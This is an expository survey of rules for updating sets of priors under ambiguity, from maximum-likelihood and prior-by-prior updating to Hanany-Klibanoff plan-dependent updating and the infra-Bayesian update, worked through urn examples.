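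Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2009), in *Comparing Three Ways to Update Choquet Beliefs*, object that the fixed prize can change an agent's attitude to ambiguity. They consider agents that put some weight on an ordinary probability distribution and divide the rest between the best and the worst outcome. Suppose such an agent puts weight 0.6 on the distribution and 0.2 on each extreme, learns an event with probability 1/2, and is then offered a bet that wins with probability 1/2 given the event. Under the Dempster-Shafer rule, the agent values the bet at 0.3, because all the weight left on the extremes goes to the worst outcome. Under the optimistic rule, the value is 0.7. The capacity version of prior-by-prior updating keeps the even split between the extremes, so the value is 0.5. The objection does not apply to a maxmin agent, which was fully pessimistic to begin with, but it shows that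 the Dempster-Shafer rule suits the pessimistic agents for whom Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed it, and not ambiguity-sensitive agents in general.

### What one draw can teach

On the urn, "not yellow" has probability 1/3 + a, where a is the probability of red. This is highest at a = 5/12, so the rule discards every other prior. The remaining posterior is 4/9 for black and 5/9 for red, and the agent bets on red in both versions of the problem. Where yellow pays 1, this was already its plan. Where yellow pays 0, it had planned to bet on black, so it reverses its plan and loses 1/12, the same amount that prior-by-prior updating loses in the other version. The agent also rejects Hanany and Klibanoff's hedge, which pays a sure 19/36, because the bet on red is worth 20/36.

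The agent has also lost all its ambiguity after learning that one ball was not yellow. A wider set of priors would make the inference more drastic. If the agent had allowed for any division of the 80 balls between red and yellow, a single ball that was not yellow would convince it that the urn contained no yellow balls. Cheng uses an urn of this kind to illustrate the rule.

Hill (2022) makes the same complaint in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, arguing that neither standard rule gives a sensible response to early evidence when the agent starts from complete ignorance. Hill's example is a venture capitalist who is considering a drug based on an untested technology and regards every cure rate from 0 to 1 as possible. If the first patient recovers, maximum-likelihood updating leaves only the hypothesis that the drug always works. Prior-by-prior updating leaves the range as wide as it was,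 however many patients recover.

### Heyen's two urns

*Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating* (Heyen, 2017) argues that discarding priors can turn a cautious agent into a bold one for no good reason. In the paper's example, each of two urns contains one black ball, one white ball and a third ball that is either black or white. A fair coin decided the colour of the third ball in the risky urn. The agent knows nothing about how the colour was decided in the ambiguous urn, and allows every probability from 0 to 1 that the third ball is black.

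Before any draw, a bet that pays 1 on black is worth 1/2 on the risky urn and 1/3 on the ambiguous one. Someone then draws a black ball from each urn and puts both back. For the risky urn, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the third ball is black to 2/3, so the bet is worth 5/9. For the ambiguous urn, maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the prior that assigned probability 1 to the third ball being black, so the bet is worth 2/3. The agent now prefers the ambiguous urn, although it received the same evidence about both.

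In his own calculation, Heyen uses a milder rule, which keeps every prior that gave the evidence at least 4/5 of the highest probability any prior gave it. The worst remaining prior gives a probability of 3/5 that the third ball is black, and Bayes' rule raises this to 3/4. The bet on the ambiguous urn is then worth 7/12, which is still more than 5/9.

Heyen also compares this agent with a less cautious one, whose probabilities for a black third ball initially run only from 1/4 to 3/4. The less cautious agent first values the ambiguous bet at 5/12, above the first agent's 1/3. After the black draw and the same 4/5 test, it values the bet at 11/21, below the first agent's 7/12. The first agent becomes the less cautious of the two because its larger set contained an extreme prior that fitted the evidence better than any prior in the smaller set. This cannot happen under prior-by-prior updating,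 because if one set of priors contains another, it still does after both are updated.

Lowering the threshold for keeping priors would help in this case. Under the prior with even odds for the third ball, the black draw had 3/4 of the highest probability it had under any prior, so any threshold below 3/4 would keep that prior. But Heyen proves that for every positive threshold, the same problem arises with some larger urn and series of draws. Suppose k balls are of unknown colour, and a Bayesian agent gives equal probability to each of the k + 1 possible numbers of black balls among them. After a long run of black draws, the run's probability under this prior falls to about 1/(k + 1) of its probability if all k balls are black. With enough unknown balls, this ratio is below any given positive threshold, and the cautious agent discards a prior that the Bayesian still uses. The cautious agent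 must then value some act more highly than the Bayesian does, though the proof does not guarantee that this act is a bet on the next ball.

A defender of maximum likelihood can reply that agents with different sets of priors began with different opinions. The second agent had ruled out in advance that the third ball was almost certainly black, so a black draw naturally changes its beliefs less. This reply would be convincing if the first agent's extreme priors were serious hypotheses about the urn. But in Heyen's example the agent holds them only because it knows nothing about the third ball, and a single draw is weak evidence for adopting one of them. Heyen recommends updating every prior and excluding from the initial set any prior too certain to learn from evidence.

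### Rules between the two extremes

Several authors have looked for a rule that discards some priors but not nearly all of them. Cheng's relative maximum likelihood rule shrinks the whole set towards the priors that gave the event the highest probability. The agent picks a number α between 0 and 1, replaces each prior q with every mixture αp + (1 − α)q in which p is one of these maximum-likelihood priors, and applies Bayes' rule to each mixture. The rule reduces to prior-by-prior updating when α is 0 and to maximum-likelihood updating when α is 1.

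In the urn example, the probability of red in the shrunken set ranges from 1/4 + α/6 to 5/12. After "not yellow", a bet on black is worth 4/9 for every α, and a bet on red is worth (3 + 2α)/(7 + 2α), which equals 4/9 at α = 1/10. The agent bets on black and abandons its plan to bet on red if α is below 1/10, and it bets on red and abandons its plan to bet on black if α is above 1/10. The compromise therefore only changes which version of the problem produces the reversal. Heyen's objection also applies, because in the two-urn example the agent drops the even-odds prior when α exceeds 1/2.

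Cheng keeps consequentialism and weakens dynamic consistency. If f is worth x given E, then "f on E, x off E" may be worth less than x beforehand, but "f on E, z off E" must be at least as good as "x on E, z off E" once z is large enough. These inequalities hold whenever the agent updates a set between the maximum-likelihood priors and the full set. A further axiom restricts when acts that were equally good beforehand must stay equally good, and this singles out Cheng's rule for shrinking the set.

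The choice of α can matter a great deal in applications. Economists have designed schemes in which a sender benefits from giving ambiguous information to a receiver who updates prior by prior. Cheng finds that one such scheme is worse for the sender than the best unambiguous scheme if the receiver leans even slightly towards maximum likelihood. Cheng also constructs another ambiguous scheme that benefits the sender for every value of α.

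In Kovach's (2015) *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, the agent keeps the priors that gave E at least a fraction ρ of the highest probability any prior gave it, then updates them by Bayes' rule. Heyen's milder rule is of this type, with ρ = 4/5. Unlike Cheng's rule, Kovach's never drops a prior while keeping another that made E less likely. On the 120-ball urn, the agent keeps every prior if ρ is at most 7/9. The agent bets on black when ρ is below 4/5 and on red when it is above.

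An intermediate cut-off can also produce a preference that neither extreme would. In one of Kovach's examples, the agent's set consists of three priors over red, blue and yellow, (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and their mixtures. Before the draw, a bet that pays 10 on blue is worth 2 and the same bet on red is worth 1. After "not yellow", the two bets are worth 2.5 each under prior-by-prior updating and 5 each under maximum likelihood. With ρ = 1/2, the bet on red is worth 3 and the bet on blue 2.5, so the agent reverses its original ranking. Kovach defends the reversal as a reasonable inference. The third prior was the main reason to avoid red, and it also gave yellow a probability of 0.6.

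Kovach, too, assumes consequentialism. The rule keeps part of dynamic consistency, a one-way requirement about sure payoffs. If "f on E, x off E" was at least as good as x beforehand, then f must be at least as good as x after E. Learning E can therefore reverse a preference for the sure payoff, but not one for the uncertain act. Kovach also proves that a higher ρ makes the agent less ambiguity-averse after E, so the growing boldness in Heyen's example is partly an intended effect of the rule. It is still troubling that the more cautious of two agents can become the bolder one when both use the same ρ.

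The order in which the agent learns the evidence can also matter. Suppose one prior gives E a probability of 0.9 and a smaller event F, contained in E, a probability of 0.1, while another prior gives both events 0.8. A maximum-likelihood agent that learns E first keeps only the first prior, and still has only that prior after learning F. If it had learned F first, it would have kept only the second. Kovach shows that, among the rules with a cut-off, only prior-by-prior updating always avoids this dependence.

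None of these rules helps an agent whose set is too narrow from the start, because an agent with a single prior has no other prior to use. Hill's confidence rule gives the agent a nested family of sets. The small sets represent opinions it holds with little confidence, and the large ones represent what it is confident of. The agent uses larger sets for more important decisions. After E, it keeps the priors in each set that gave E at least a minimum probability, which is lower for larger sets. If no prior in a small set meets the minimum, the agent uses the larger sets.

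Suppose an agent uses a fair coin as its only hypothesis for small bets, and allows any chance of heads from 0.1 to 0.9 for large ones. To be kept, a hypothesis must have given the observed event a probability of at least 0.05 for small bets and 0.001 for large ones. The agent then sees ten heads in a row. This had a probability of about 0.00098 under the fair coin, so the agent drops that hypothesis. In the larger set, only coins with a chance of heads above about 0.501 meet the 0.001 minimum. The agent now uses the range from 0.501 to 0.9 even for small bets, so the surprise has made its beliefs for those bets less precise. Hill has in mind financial crises, in which investors find that a model they trusted assigned almost no probability to what just happened.

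Hill takes consequentialism as an axiom. The condition that links old and new preferences applies to comparisons between "f on E, c off E" and a sure c. If all such preferences for the uncertain act survive the news at one level of importance, they must all survive at every higher level. The agent may therefore give up high-confidence opinions only if it also gives up some lower-confidence ones.

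The most recent of these rules drops ambiguity aversion altogether. In *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* (Suleymanov, 2025), the agent has a benchmark prior, its best guess, and a set of other priors that it cannot rule out. It maximises ordinary expected utility under the benchmark. When E happens, it finds the plausible priors that assigned E the highest probability. From their posteriors, it adopts the one closest in relative entropy to the benchmark's Bayesian posterior. If every plausible prior assigns E the same probability, this amounts to applying Bayes' rule to the benchmark.

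The new posterior gives no weight to states outside E, so the rule satisfies consequentialism. Suleymanov describes it as being as dynamically consistent as its other requirements allow, but the agent can still reverse its plan when E is ambiguous. Suppose the agent faces the 120-ball urn with the usual set of plausible priors and a benchmark that gives red a probability of 0.3. It plans to bet on black whatever yellow pays, since black has a higher probability, 1/3. After "not yellow", the only prior left is a = 5/12, and the agent switches to red in both versions. Since the original plan involved no hedging and no worst case, the reversal comes entirely from using the news to choose among priors.

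## Keeping sets of priors without reversing plans

Prior-by-prior updating and maximum-likelihood updating both work with almost any closed convex set of priors, and neither depends on what the agent planned. Under each rule, the agent reverses its plan in the example of the urn with 120 balls. An agent can avoid such reversals and still represent its beliefs by a set of priors by changing one of these two features. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider restrict the sets that an agent may start with. Hanany and Klibanoff allow any set, but let the agent's plan and its available options determine which priors it updates.

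### Rectangular sets

In a problem with one piece of news, each prior consists of a marginal, which gives the probabilities of the possible messages, and a conditional distribution for each message. A set of priors is rectangular, as Wang requires, if combining any prior's marginal with conditionals from other priors in the set always gives a prior in the set. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) fixes in advance what the agent will learn and when. It proves that a consequentialist agent with maxmin preferences at every stage is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates prior by prior. The agent can then evaluate a plan by backward induction, taking the worst conditional after each message and then the worst marginal, and the conditional it planned for will still be the worst one when the message arrives.

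The set of priors for the urn is not rectangular. The probability of "not yellow" ranges from 7/12 to 3/4, and the probability of black given "not yellow" ranges from 4/9 to 4/7, but their product, the probability of black, is 1/3 under every prior. If the set is enlarged to combine every marginal with every conditional, the probability of black ranges from 7/12 × 4/9 = 7/27 to 3/4 × 4/7 = 3/7. The larger set changes two of the four values that the agent assigns before the draw.

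| Plan | Yellow pays 0 | Yellow pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 7/27 (was 1/3) | 7/12 (unchanged) |
| Bet on red | 1/4 (unchanged) | 4/7 (was 2/3) |

The agent now plans to bet on black in both versions and still wants to after hearing "not yellow", but it has lost the preference for known odds that the original set represented. It knows that exactly 40 of the 120 balls are black, yet it values a bet on black as if there might be only about 31.

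Rectangularity removes dilation, but with a similar drawback. In the example of the fair coin and the message "match" or "no match", the rectangular set gives heads a probability from 0.4 to 0.6 before any message. The message no longer widens the range, because the agent already treats the fair coin as possibly biased.

Epstein and Schneider discuss an urn of the same kind and accept that dynamic consistency is problematic there. They also distinguish the probability laws an agent considers possible from the set of priors that represents its preferences. The set of priors also reflects backward induction, so on this reading the 7/27 is not a hypothesis about the urn. Their model is more natural when the agent's beliefs are about the next step of a process. For example, an agent may think that a random walk goes up with probability between 0.4 and 0.6 at each step, whatever happened before.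 The set built from these one-step beliefs is automatically rectangular.

Whether a set is rectangular depends on what the agent is going to learn. The original set for the urn would be rectangular if the agent were going to learn whether the ball is black, since black has the same probability under every prior. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) derives a similar condition for agents that weight the priors instead of looking only at the worst one.

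### Letting the plan select the priors

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original set of priors and both of the agent's plans. Their consistency axiom is the weak version of dynamic consistency described earlier. If the agent chooses an act g from a menu B of feasible acts, then after E, g must be at least as good as every act in B that agrees with g off E. The updated preference may depend on g and B as well as on E. The axiom applies only to the chosen plan, and Hanany and Klibanoff prove that several stronger versions are impossible for maxmin agents.

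Hanany and Klibanoff first consider rules that apply Bayes' rule to some priors and discard the rest. Suppose that every prior gives E positive probability and that the agent can randomise among its options, so that B is convex. A prior supports g if no feasible act that agrees with g off E has a higher expected payoff under that prior. They show that such a rule satisfies the axiom exactly when, in every problem, at least one of the posteriors in the updated set that minimise g's expected payoff comes from a prior that supports g.

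To see why this is sufficient, let q be such a posterior. The value of g after E is its expected payoff under q. Any feasible act f that agrees with g off E has no higher expected payoff under q, because the two acts differ only on E. The value of f after E is its lowest expected payoff over the updated set, so it is no higher than f's expected payoff under q, and therefore no higher than the value of g.

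The converse has a geometric proof. If g is best after E, the set of feasible acts that agree with g off E does not overlap with the set of acts the agent would then prefer to g. Both sets are convex, so a hyperplane separates them. Its coefficients, rescaled to sum to 1, form a probability distribution on E that supports g and gives g its lowest expected payoff. A similar argument about the choice before the news shows that at least one of the original priors supports g, so a consistent update always exists.

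The characterisation leads to an algorithm for building the updated set:

1. Find the priors that support g.
2. Choose one of them, r, and put its posterior in the updated set.
3. Add any other posteriors under which g has at least as high an expected payoff as under the posterior of r, keeping the set closed and convex.

Every consistent rule of this type can be built this way. An agent that wants to keep as much ambiguity as possible chooses the supporting prior whose posterior is worst for g, then adds every posterior that step 3 allows.

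In the version of the urn problem where yellow pays 0, the plan is to bet on black. The supporting priors are those that make black at least as likely as red, so a is at most 1/3. Their posteriors give black a probability from 1/2 to 4/7. In the version where yellow pays 1, the plan is to bet on red. The supporting priors are those where a is at least 1/3, and their posteriors give black a probability from 4/9 to 1/2. In each version, the planned bet is worth 1/2 after the announcement and the other bet is worth less, so the agent keeps both plans.

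The two ranges share the value 1/2, but adding Hanany and Klibanoff's hedge, which pays a sure 19/36 after the announcement, rules that value out. If the plan is to bet on black, a prior that supports the bet must now give it an expected payoff at least as high as the hedge's, so the posterior probability of black must be at least 19/36. If the plan is to bet on red, the posterior probability of red must be at least 19/36, so the posterior probability of black can be at most 17/36.

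| Largest range for black after "not yellow" | Yellow pays 0 | Yellow pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hedge | 1/2 to 4/7 | 4/9 to 1/2 |
| With the hedge | 19/36 to 4/7 | 4/9 to 17/36 |

With the hedge available, the ranges no longer overlap, so no single set of posteriors can preserve both plans.

This selection of priors is hard to see as learning about the urn, because the same announcement moves the agent's beliefs in opposite directions depending on what yellow pays. If yellow pays 0, the agent discards the priors that made "not yellow" most likely, and if yellow pays 1, it discards those that made "not yellow" least likely. Hanany and Klibanoff explain that an ambiguity-averse agent weights the states differently when it justifies different choices, and they find it natural for this weighting to affect how the agent interprets news. The updated set represents the part of the agent's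 original uncertainty that is compatible with its plan.

The conflict disappears if the original set of priors is rectangular with respect to the news. At least one prior that is worst for the whole plan then supports the plan and also has the worst posterior for it, so step 3 lets the agent keep every posterior. Hanany and Klibanoff show that their most cautious rule is then the same as prior-by-prior updating.

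### Updating a penalty with the plan in view

In 2009, Hanany and Klibanoff extended the approach to a broad class of ambiguity-averse preferences that includes variational ones. The test for consistency is almost unchanged. At least one of the distributions that minimise the expected payoff of g plus the updated penalty must be the posterior of a distribution that supports g, but the supporting distribution no longer has to belong to a set of priors.

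To build an updated penalty, Hanany and Klibanoff start with a distribution r that supports g and minimises p(g) + c(p) before the news. The original penalty c applies to distributions over all the states, while the new one needs to apply to distributions over E. They therefore use r to fill in what is missing. For a distribution p on E, let p ⊗ r be the distribution that gives E the probability r(E), divides that probability within E as p does, and agrees with r off E. The updated penalty is

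c_E(p) = (c(p ⊗ r) − k) / r(E),

where k is the lowest value of c(q ⊗ r) over all distributions q on E. Distributions that give positive probability to states outside E receive an infinite penalty.

Dividing by r(E) rescales the penalty to match the payoffs, as in Li's formula. Subtracting k makes the lowest penalty 0, as the definition of a variational preference requires. The subtraction lowers the value of every act by the same amount, so it does not change their ranking.

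The agent keeps its plan because r was already the worst case for g. Under p ⊗ r, the expected payoff of g is r(E) × p(g) plus a fixed amount from the states off E. Since r minimises expected payoff plus penalty over all distributions, setting p to r's posterior minimises that sum over distributions of the form p ⊗ r. The posterior therefore also minimises p(g) + c_E(p). Since r supports g, the test is satisfied.

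Hanany and Klibanoff's formula differs from Li's in how it treats the states off E. Li takes the lowest rescaled penalty over all ways of completing p, regardless of the plan, while Hanany and Klibanoff complete p with r, which depends on the plan. Suppose again that the agent's penalty on q is the sum of q(s)²/(1/4) over four states, minus 1, and let E be the first two states. For the posterior that is certain of the first state, Li's formula gives a penalty of 0.9, and Hanany and Klibanoff's gives 2r(E). If the agent's plan yields 1 on E and 0 elsewhere, the worst-case distribution r gives E a probability of 3/8, so the penalty is 0.75. If the plan yields 0 on E and 1 elsewhere, r(E) is 5/8 and the penalty is 1.25.

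This formula sometimes retains less ambiguity than the algorithm for sets. For the maxmin agent in the urn, p ⊗ r has a finite penalty only if it is one of the priors, all of which give black a probability of 1/3. p ⊗ r gives black that probability only when p is the posterior of r. The formula therefore leaves the agent with one posterior, while the algorithm lets it keep the whole range from 1/2 to 4/7 where yellow pays 0.

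### Why Bayes' rule suffices for multiplier preferences

For multiplier preferences, the plan has no effect on the formula. With the reference distribution written as π, their relative-entropy penalty is

c(p) = θ × the sum over s of p(s) ln(p(s)/π(s)),

where θ is a positive constant. A higher θ means that the agent trusts π more. As in the calculation for Li's formula, the penalty on p ⊗ r splits into a part for the states inside E, which is proportional to r(E), and parts that do not involve p. Subtracting k removes those other parts, and dividing by r(E) removes the last trace of r, leaving

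c_E(p) = θ × the sum over s in E of p(s) ln(p(s)/π(s | E)).

where π(s | E) is the probability that Bayes' rule gives s after E. This is the original penalty with π updated by Bayes' rule and θ unchanged, as under Li's formula.

The reason becomes clearer if we carry out the minimisation over p in the definition of the preference. A multiplier agent values an act f at

V(f) = −θ ln(the sum over s of π(s) e^(−f(s)/θ)).

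The agent therefore ranks acts like an expected-utility agent with the single prior π and utility −e^(−x/θ) for each payoff x. Its preferences satisfy the sure-thing principle, so Bayes' rule preserves its plans, as it does under expected utility. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) shows that these are the only variational preferences that satisfy the sure-thing principle.

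The agent is still cautious. With θ = 1, it values a bet that pays 1 with a reference probability of 1/2 at about 0.38. However, like an expected-utility agent, it ranks black and red the same way whatever yellow pays, so it cannot have the preferences that make the urn difficult. Multiplier preferences avoid the conflict between dynamic consistency and consequentialism by excluding the pattern of choices that produces it.

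### Beliefs that depend on the menu and the plan

To keep both of its plans in the urn example, a maxmin agent must base its updated beliefs on more than its priors and the news. Adding the plan is not enough, because Hanany and Klibanoff prove that every consistent rule that returns a set of posteriors must also depend on the menu of available options.

In the urn example, suppose the agent plans to take an act that pays 2 on black and 1 on red or yellow. On one menu, the agent can also move up to one unit of payoff between black and red, one for one. On another menu, each unit on red trades for 0.9 units on black. Before the draw, the planned act is strictly best on both menus. Its expected payoff is 4/3 under every prior because it pays the same on red and yellow, while any trade would expose the agent to the unknown proportion of red balls and lower its worst-case expected payoff.

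Once the agent learns "not yellow", that protection no longer matters. The planned act pays more on black than on red, so its value depends on the lowest posterior probability of black, b. With the one-for-one menu, the agent would want to move payoff to red if b were below 1/2 and to black if b were above 1/2, so it keeps its plan only if b is 1/2. With the other menu, it keeps its plan only if 0.9b = 1 − b, so b must be 10/19. The agent needs different beliefs in the two cases because it turned down different options, even though the priors, the plan and the news are the same.

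This problem arises because maxmin preferences have a kink at the planned act, so the same act can be best on menus with different rates of exchange. Hanany and Klibanoff show that if a variational agent's preferences have no kinks, their formula allows only one r for each plan, and the menu has no further effect. The plan still matters, as the penalties of 0.75 and 1.25 show.

A maxmin agent's updated belief need only depend on the menu options that agree with the plan off E and that no other such option dominates on E. The update can also ignore which of several equally good plans the agent chose, although this may remove more ambiguity. Hanany and Klibanoff give a three-state example in which several plans on the menu tie and the agent learns that the third state is not the true one. Their most cautious rule that keeps tied plans tied gives the first state a probability from 0.125 to 0.6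 with one of these plans, and from 0.6 to 7/9 with another. A rule that ignores which plan was chosen must stay within both ranges, so the only probability left is 0.6.

The extra calculation is manageable. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) provides algorithms for maxmin agents, described there as easy to implement. Interpreting the resulting beliefs is harder. When the hedge is on the menu and the agent uses the most cautious rule, it values a bet on black after "not yellow" at 19/36 if yellow would have paid 0, and at 4/9 if yellow would have paid 1. An observer who knows only the agent's priors and the announcement cannot predict which value it will use. The agent also cannot report its updated belief as a summary of the evidence for someone else to use in a different problem.

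Epstein and Schneider object to this kind of dependence in a model of robust control, an approach that Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought into economics for agents that distrust their models. The agent's set of priors contains every distribution within a fixed relative entropy of a reference distribution. After news, the agent keeps only posteriors that are no farther from the reference posterior than the posterior of the distribution that was worst for its original plan. Epstein and Schneider compare two situations in which a consumer has the same wealth left and faces the same prices in every contingency that can still occur. The situations differ in the prices the consumer would have faced in a contingency that did not occur. The consumer's original plans therefore had different worst cases, so it now makes different consumption choices even though its information and remaining options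 are the same. Multiplier preferences, which penalise relative entropy instead of capping it, do not have this effect.

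## The infra-Bayesian update and the value of branches that did not happen

Hanany and Klibanoff preserve the agent's plans by choosing which priors to update, while the infra-Bayesian update does so without choosing among the priors. For each prior, the agent records that prior's probability for the states that are still possible, along with the off-history term, which is how much the agent expected to receive under that prior in the states that the news has ruled out.

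Alex Appel and Vanessa Kosoy introduced this rule in 2020 as part of infra-Bayesianism, which they developed in response to a problem in learning theory. The strongest guarantees for a Bayesian learner assume that one of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. An agent that is part of the world cannot expect to have such a hypothesis, because it would have to describe the agent itself and other things at least as complicated. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that a Bayesian agent without such a hypothesis can become confidently wrong.

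Appel and Kosoy therefore allow a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. For example, the hypothesis that every second bit of a sequence is 0 leaves the other bits open. It corresponds to the set of all distributions under which every second bit is 0, and the agent judges a plan by its worst case over this set. Appel and Kosoy wanted a dynamically consistent way to update such sets, but could not find a good one that used the sets alone, so they attached a constant to each distribution.

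### Measures with a constant attached

An a-measure, short for affine measure, is a pair (m, b), where m gives each state a non-negative weight and b is a non-negative constant. The weights need not sum to 1. The value of an act f is m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum of m(s) × f(s) over all states s. The payoff f(s) ranges from 0, the worst, to 1, the best.

For example, suppose a referee tosses a fair coin with probability 0.6 and otherwise pays the agent 0.5. After the agent learns that the referee will toss the coin, the measure gives 0.3 to heads and 0.3 to tails. The constant is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the expected payment from the case that did not happen. A bet that pays 1 on heads is now worth 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, which equals the combined expected value of the bet and the possible payment before the referee decided.

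An infradistribution is a closed convex set of a-measures that the agent uses in the same way as a set of priors. The value of an act is

h(f) = the minimum of m(f) + b over all pairs (m, b) in the set.

The set must also be normalised, so that h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, where the arguments 0 and 1 are the acts that yield 0 and 1 in every state. The smallest constant in the set is then 0, and the smallest sum of a constant and its measure's total weight is 1.

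A set of priors satisfies these conditions if every prior gets the constant 0. Infradistributions of this kind are called crisp. A variational preference also satisfies them, because its penalty c(p) can serve as the constant attached to p. Infradistributions also allow measures with total weights other than 1, but much of the theory does not need this. Brittany Gelb's introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, develops hypotheses, decision rules and learnability for closed convex sets of distributions, and goes beyond them only in its fifth part.

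The function h contains everything in the set that matters for choice. It is monotone because the weights are non-negative, so raising an act's payoffs never lowers its value. It is also concave because the worst pair for a mixture of two acts may not be the worst for each act, so the mixture is worth at least the corresponding average of their values.

Conversely, with finitely many states, every continuous, concave and monotone h with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 comes from a set of a-measures. Since h is continuous and concave, it is the lower envelope of the affine functions (linear functions plus a constant) that lie on or above it. Since h is monotone, only affine functions with non-negative weights are needed. Their constants are also non-negative, because each constant is the affine function's value at the act 0, which is at least h(0) = 0.

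Several sets can produce the same h, since adding a pair that is never the worst for any act doesn't change h. Appel and Kosoy use the largest of these sets as the standard form. Aryal and colleagues, who built the first working infra-Bayesian agent, store only the corners of the set, which are enough to compute every value.

### From old values to new ones

After learning E, the agent needs to compare acts by their payoffs on E, but h applies only to acts that have a payoff in every state. The agent must therefore first choose payoffs g for the states outside E. It can then evaluate h(f on E, g off E), the value that the combined act had before the agent learned E.

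These values already rank the acts, but they are not normalised. An act that pays 0 everywhere on E may have a value above 0, because g can still pay something off E. Subtracting this value from all the others fixes the bottom of the scale, and dividing by what remains of the value of "1 on E, g off E" fixes the top. The updated infradistribution is

h_E(f) = (h(f on E, g off E) − h(0 on E, g off E)) / P,

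where P = h(1 on E, g off E) − h(0 on E, g off E).

To obtain the same update in terms of sets, consider the value of the combined act under one pair (m, b). It is the m-weighted sum of f's payoffs on E, plus the m-weighted sum of g's payoffs off E, plus b. Only the first of these terms depends on f, so the other two can form a new constant. The agent updates the set as follows:

1. Cut each measure m down to E by removing its weight on all other states.
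2. Add to each constant b the expected value of g off E under the original m.
3. Subtract the smallest of the new constants from all of them.
4. Divide every measure and every constant by P.

The smallest constant after step 2 is h(0 on E, g off E), so step 3 is the subtraction in the formula. Aryal and colleagues describe the amount added in step 2 as value that the observation has already settled. They also note that the update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it cannot create new corners. An agent that stores only the corners can therefore update them one at a time.

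Appel and Kosoy's formula allows any g. To obtain dynamic consistency, the agent sets g to the payoffs of its own plan on the branches that did not happen. Aryal and colleagues' agent does this with a single function that gives the return for every complete history of actions and observations, including histories that the observation has excluded.

The update is dynamically consistent because, for a given E and g, h_E(f) is an increasing affine function of h(f on E, g off E), so both rank acts in the same order. If g was the best plan beforehand, no feasible act that agrees with it off E was better, and none is better after the update. This argument requires only that P is positive. The update also preserves the ranking of all acts that agree with g off E, whereas Hanany and Klibanoff's axiom requires only that the chosen plan remain optimal. The formula does not refer to the menu of options,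 so the updated values don't depend on which alternatives the agent rejected.

The rule satisfies one part of consequentialism, because two acts that agree on E are equally good after E. It violates the stronger requirement that the updated preference depend only on the original preference and the event, because the updated preference also depends, through g, on the plan's payoffs outside E.

If the original belief is a single distribution p, the choice of g makes no difference. The expected payoff of g off E is then the same for every f, so the subtraction removes it, and P equals p(E). The result is the expected payoff of f after Bayes' rule. With an ambiguous belief, g does not cancel in this way, because different acts on E can have different worst cases, which can give g different expected payoffs off E.

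### Both plans in the urn

In the urn with 120 balls, black has probability 1/3 and red has probability a, between 1/4 and 5/12. The agent plans to bet on black if yellow pays 0 and on red if yellow pays 1. The announcement is "not yellow", so we only need the value of g on yellow, which is what the plan pays there. The table shows how the update changes the two corners of the set, with the weights on black and red in brackets.

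| Yellow pays | Prior | After steps 1 and 2 | After steps 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a = 1/4 | (1/3, 1/4), constant 0 | (4/7, 3/7), constant 0 |
| 0 | a = 5/12 | (1/3, 5/12), constant 0 | (4/7, 5/7), constant 0 |
| 1 | a = 1/4 | (1/3, 1/4), constant 5/12 | (4/9, 1/3), constant 2/9 |
| 1 | a = 5/12 | (1/3, 5/12), constant 1/4 | (4/9, 5/9), constant 0 |

When yellow pays 0, the second pair differs from the first only in giving red more weight, so it never gives an act a lower value. The agent therefore values every act as if it had the single distribution (4/7, 3/7). A bet on black is worth 4/7 and a bet on red 3/7, so the agent bets on black.

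When yellow pays 1, the pair with the constant 2/9 has 2/9 less weight on red than the other pair. No act pays more than 1 on red, so the constant always makes up for the missing weight. The other pair determines the value of every act, so the agent uses the single distribution (4/9, 5/9) and bets on red, as planned.

The off-history term determines the agent's choice in the second case. After the announcement, the two original priors have the same weight on black, but the one with a = 1/4 has less weight on red. Without the constants, that prior would be the worst case for any bet that pays on red, and the agent would bet on black. But yellow, which would have paid 1, had a higher probability under that prior, 5/12 against 1/4. Once the agent counts this expected payment, the prior with a = 5/12 becomes the worst case.

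Adding Hanany and Klibanoff's hedge does not change the agent's choices. After the announcement, the hedge is worth 19/36 for certain, which is less than the black bet's 4/7 in one version and the red bet's 5/9 in the other.

In both versions, the updated infradistribution is equivalent to a single distribution. If yellow instead pays something strictly between 0 and 1, it is not equivalent to any set of distributions.

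### The amount at stake

For a single distribution, the divisor P is the probability of E. In general, it is the difference in value, before the update, between receiving the best payoff throughout E and receiving the worst, with g fixed elsewhere. Appel and Kosoy suggest thinking of it as how much the agent cares about E, given what it expects outside E.

When g is 0 outside E, P is the lowest probability that any prior in the set assigns to E. When g is 1 outside E, P is the highest. In the urn example, these values are 7/12 and 3/4. For any other g, P lies between these two values. The agent can therefore have more at stake in the same announcement under one plan than under another, even though its evidence about the urn is the same.

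If P is 0, the update is undefined. For a single distribution, this happens only when E had probability 0, but with a set of priors it can happen even when many of them gave E a positive probability. Suppose the agent allows E any probability from 0 to 1/2. If its plan yields 0 when E does not happen, the worst case is that E has probability 0, so acts on E contribute nothing to the plan's value and P is 0. If the plan yields 1 when E does not happen, the worst case for an act that yields 0 on E is that E has probability 1/2. P is then 1/2, and the agent can update normally.

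P is 0 when the same pair is worst for every act and has no weight left on E. The agent's value is then that pair's constant, whatever it does. Appel and Kosoy compare this to conditioning on an event of probability 0, where Bayes' rule is also undefined. But an agent with a set of priors may have considered the event entirely possible. Its earlier preferences give it no guidance about how to act because it was indifferent among all its options on E.

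### Further news and noisy news

Suppose the agent learns E and later learns F, and uses the same plan g both times. The second update uses the value, after learning E, of the act that equals f on F and g on the rest of E. By the first update, this value is an increasing affine function of the original value of the act that equals f if both events happen and g otherwise. The second normalisation removes the effect of the first, so the result is the same as updating once on the event that both E and F happened.

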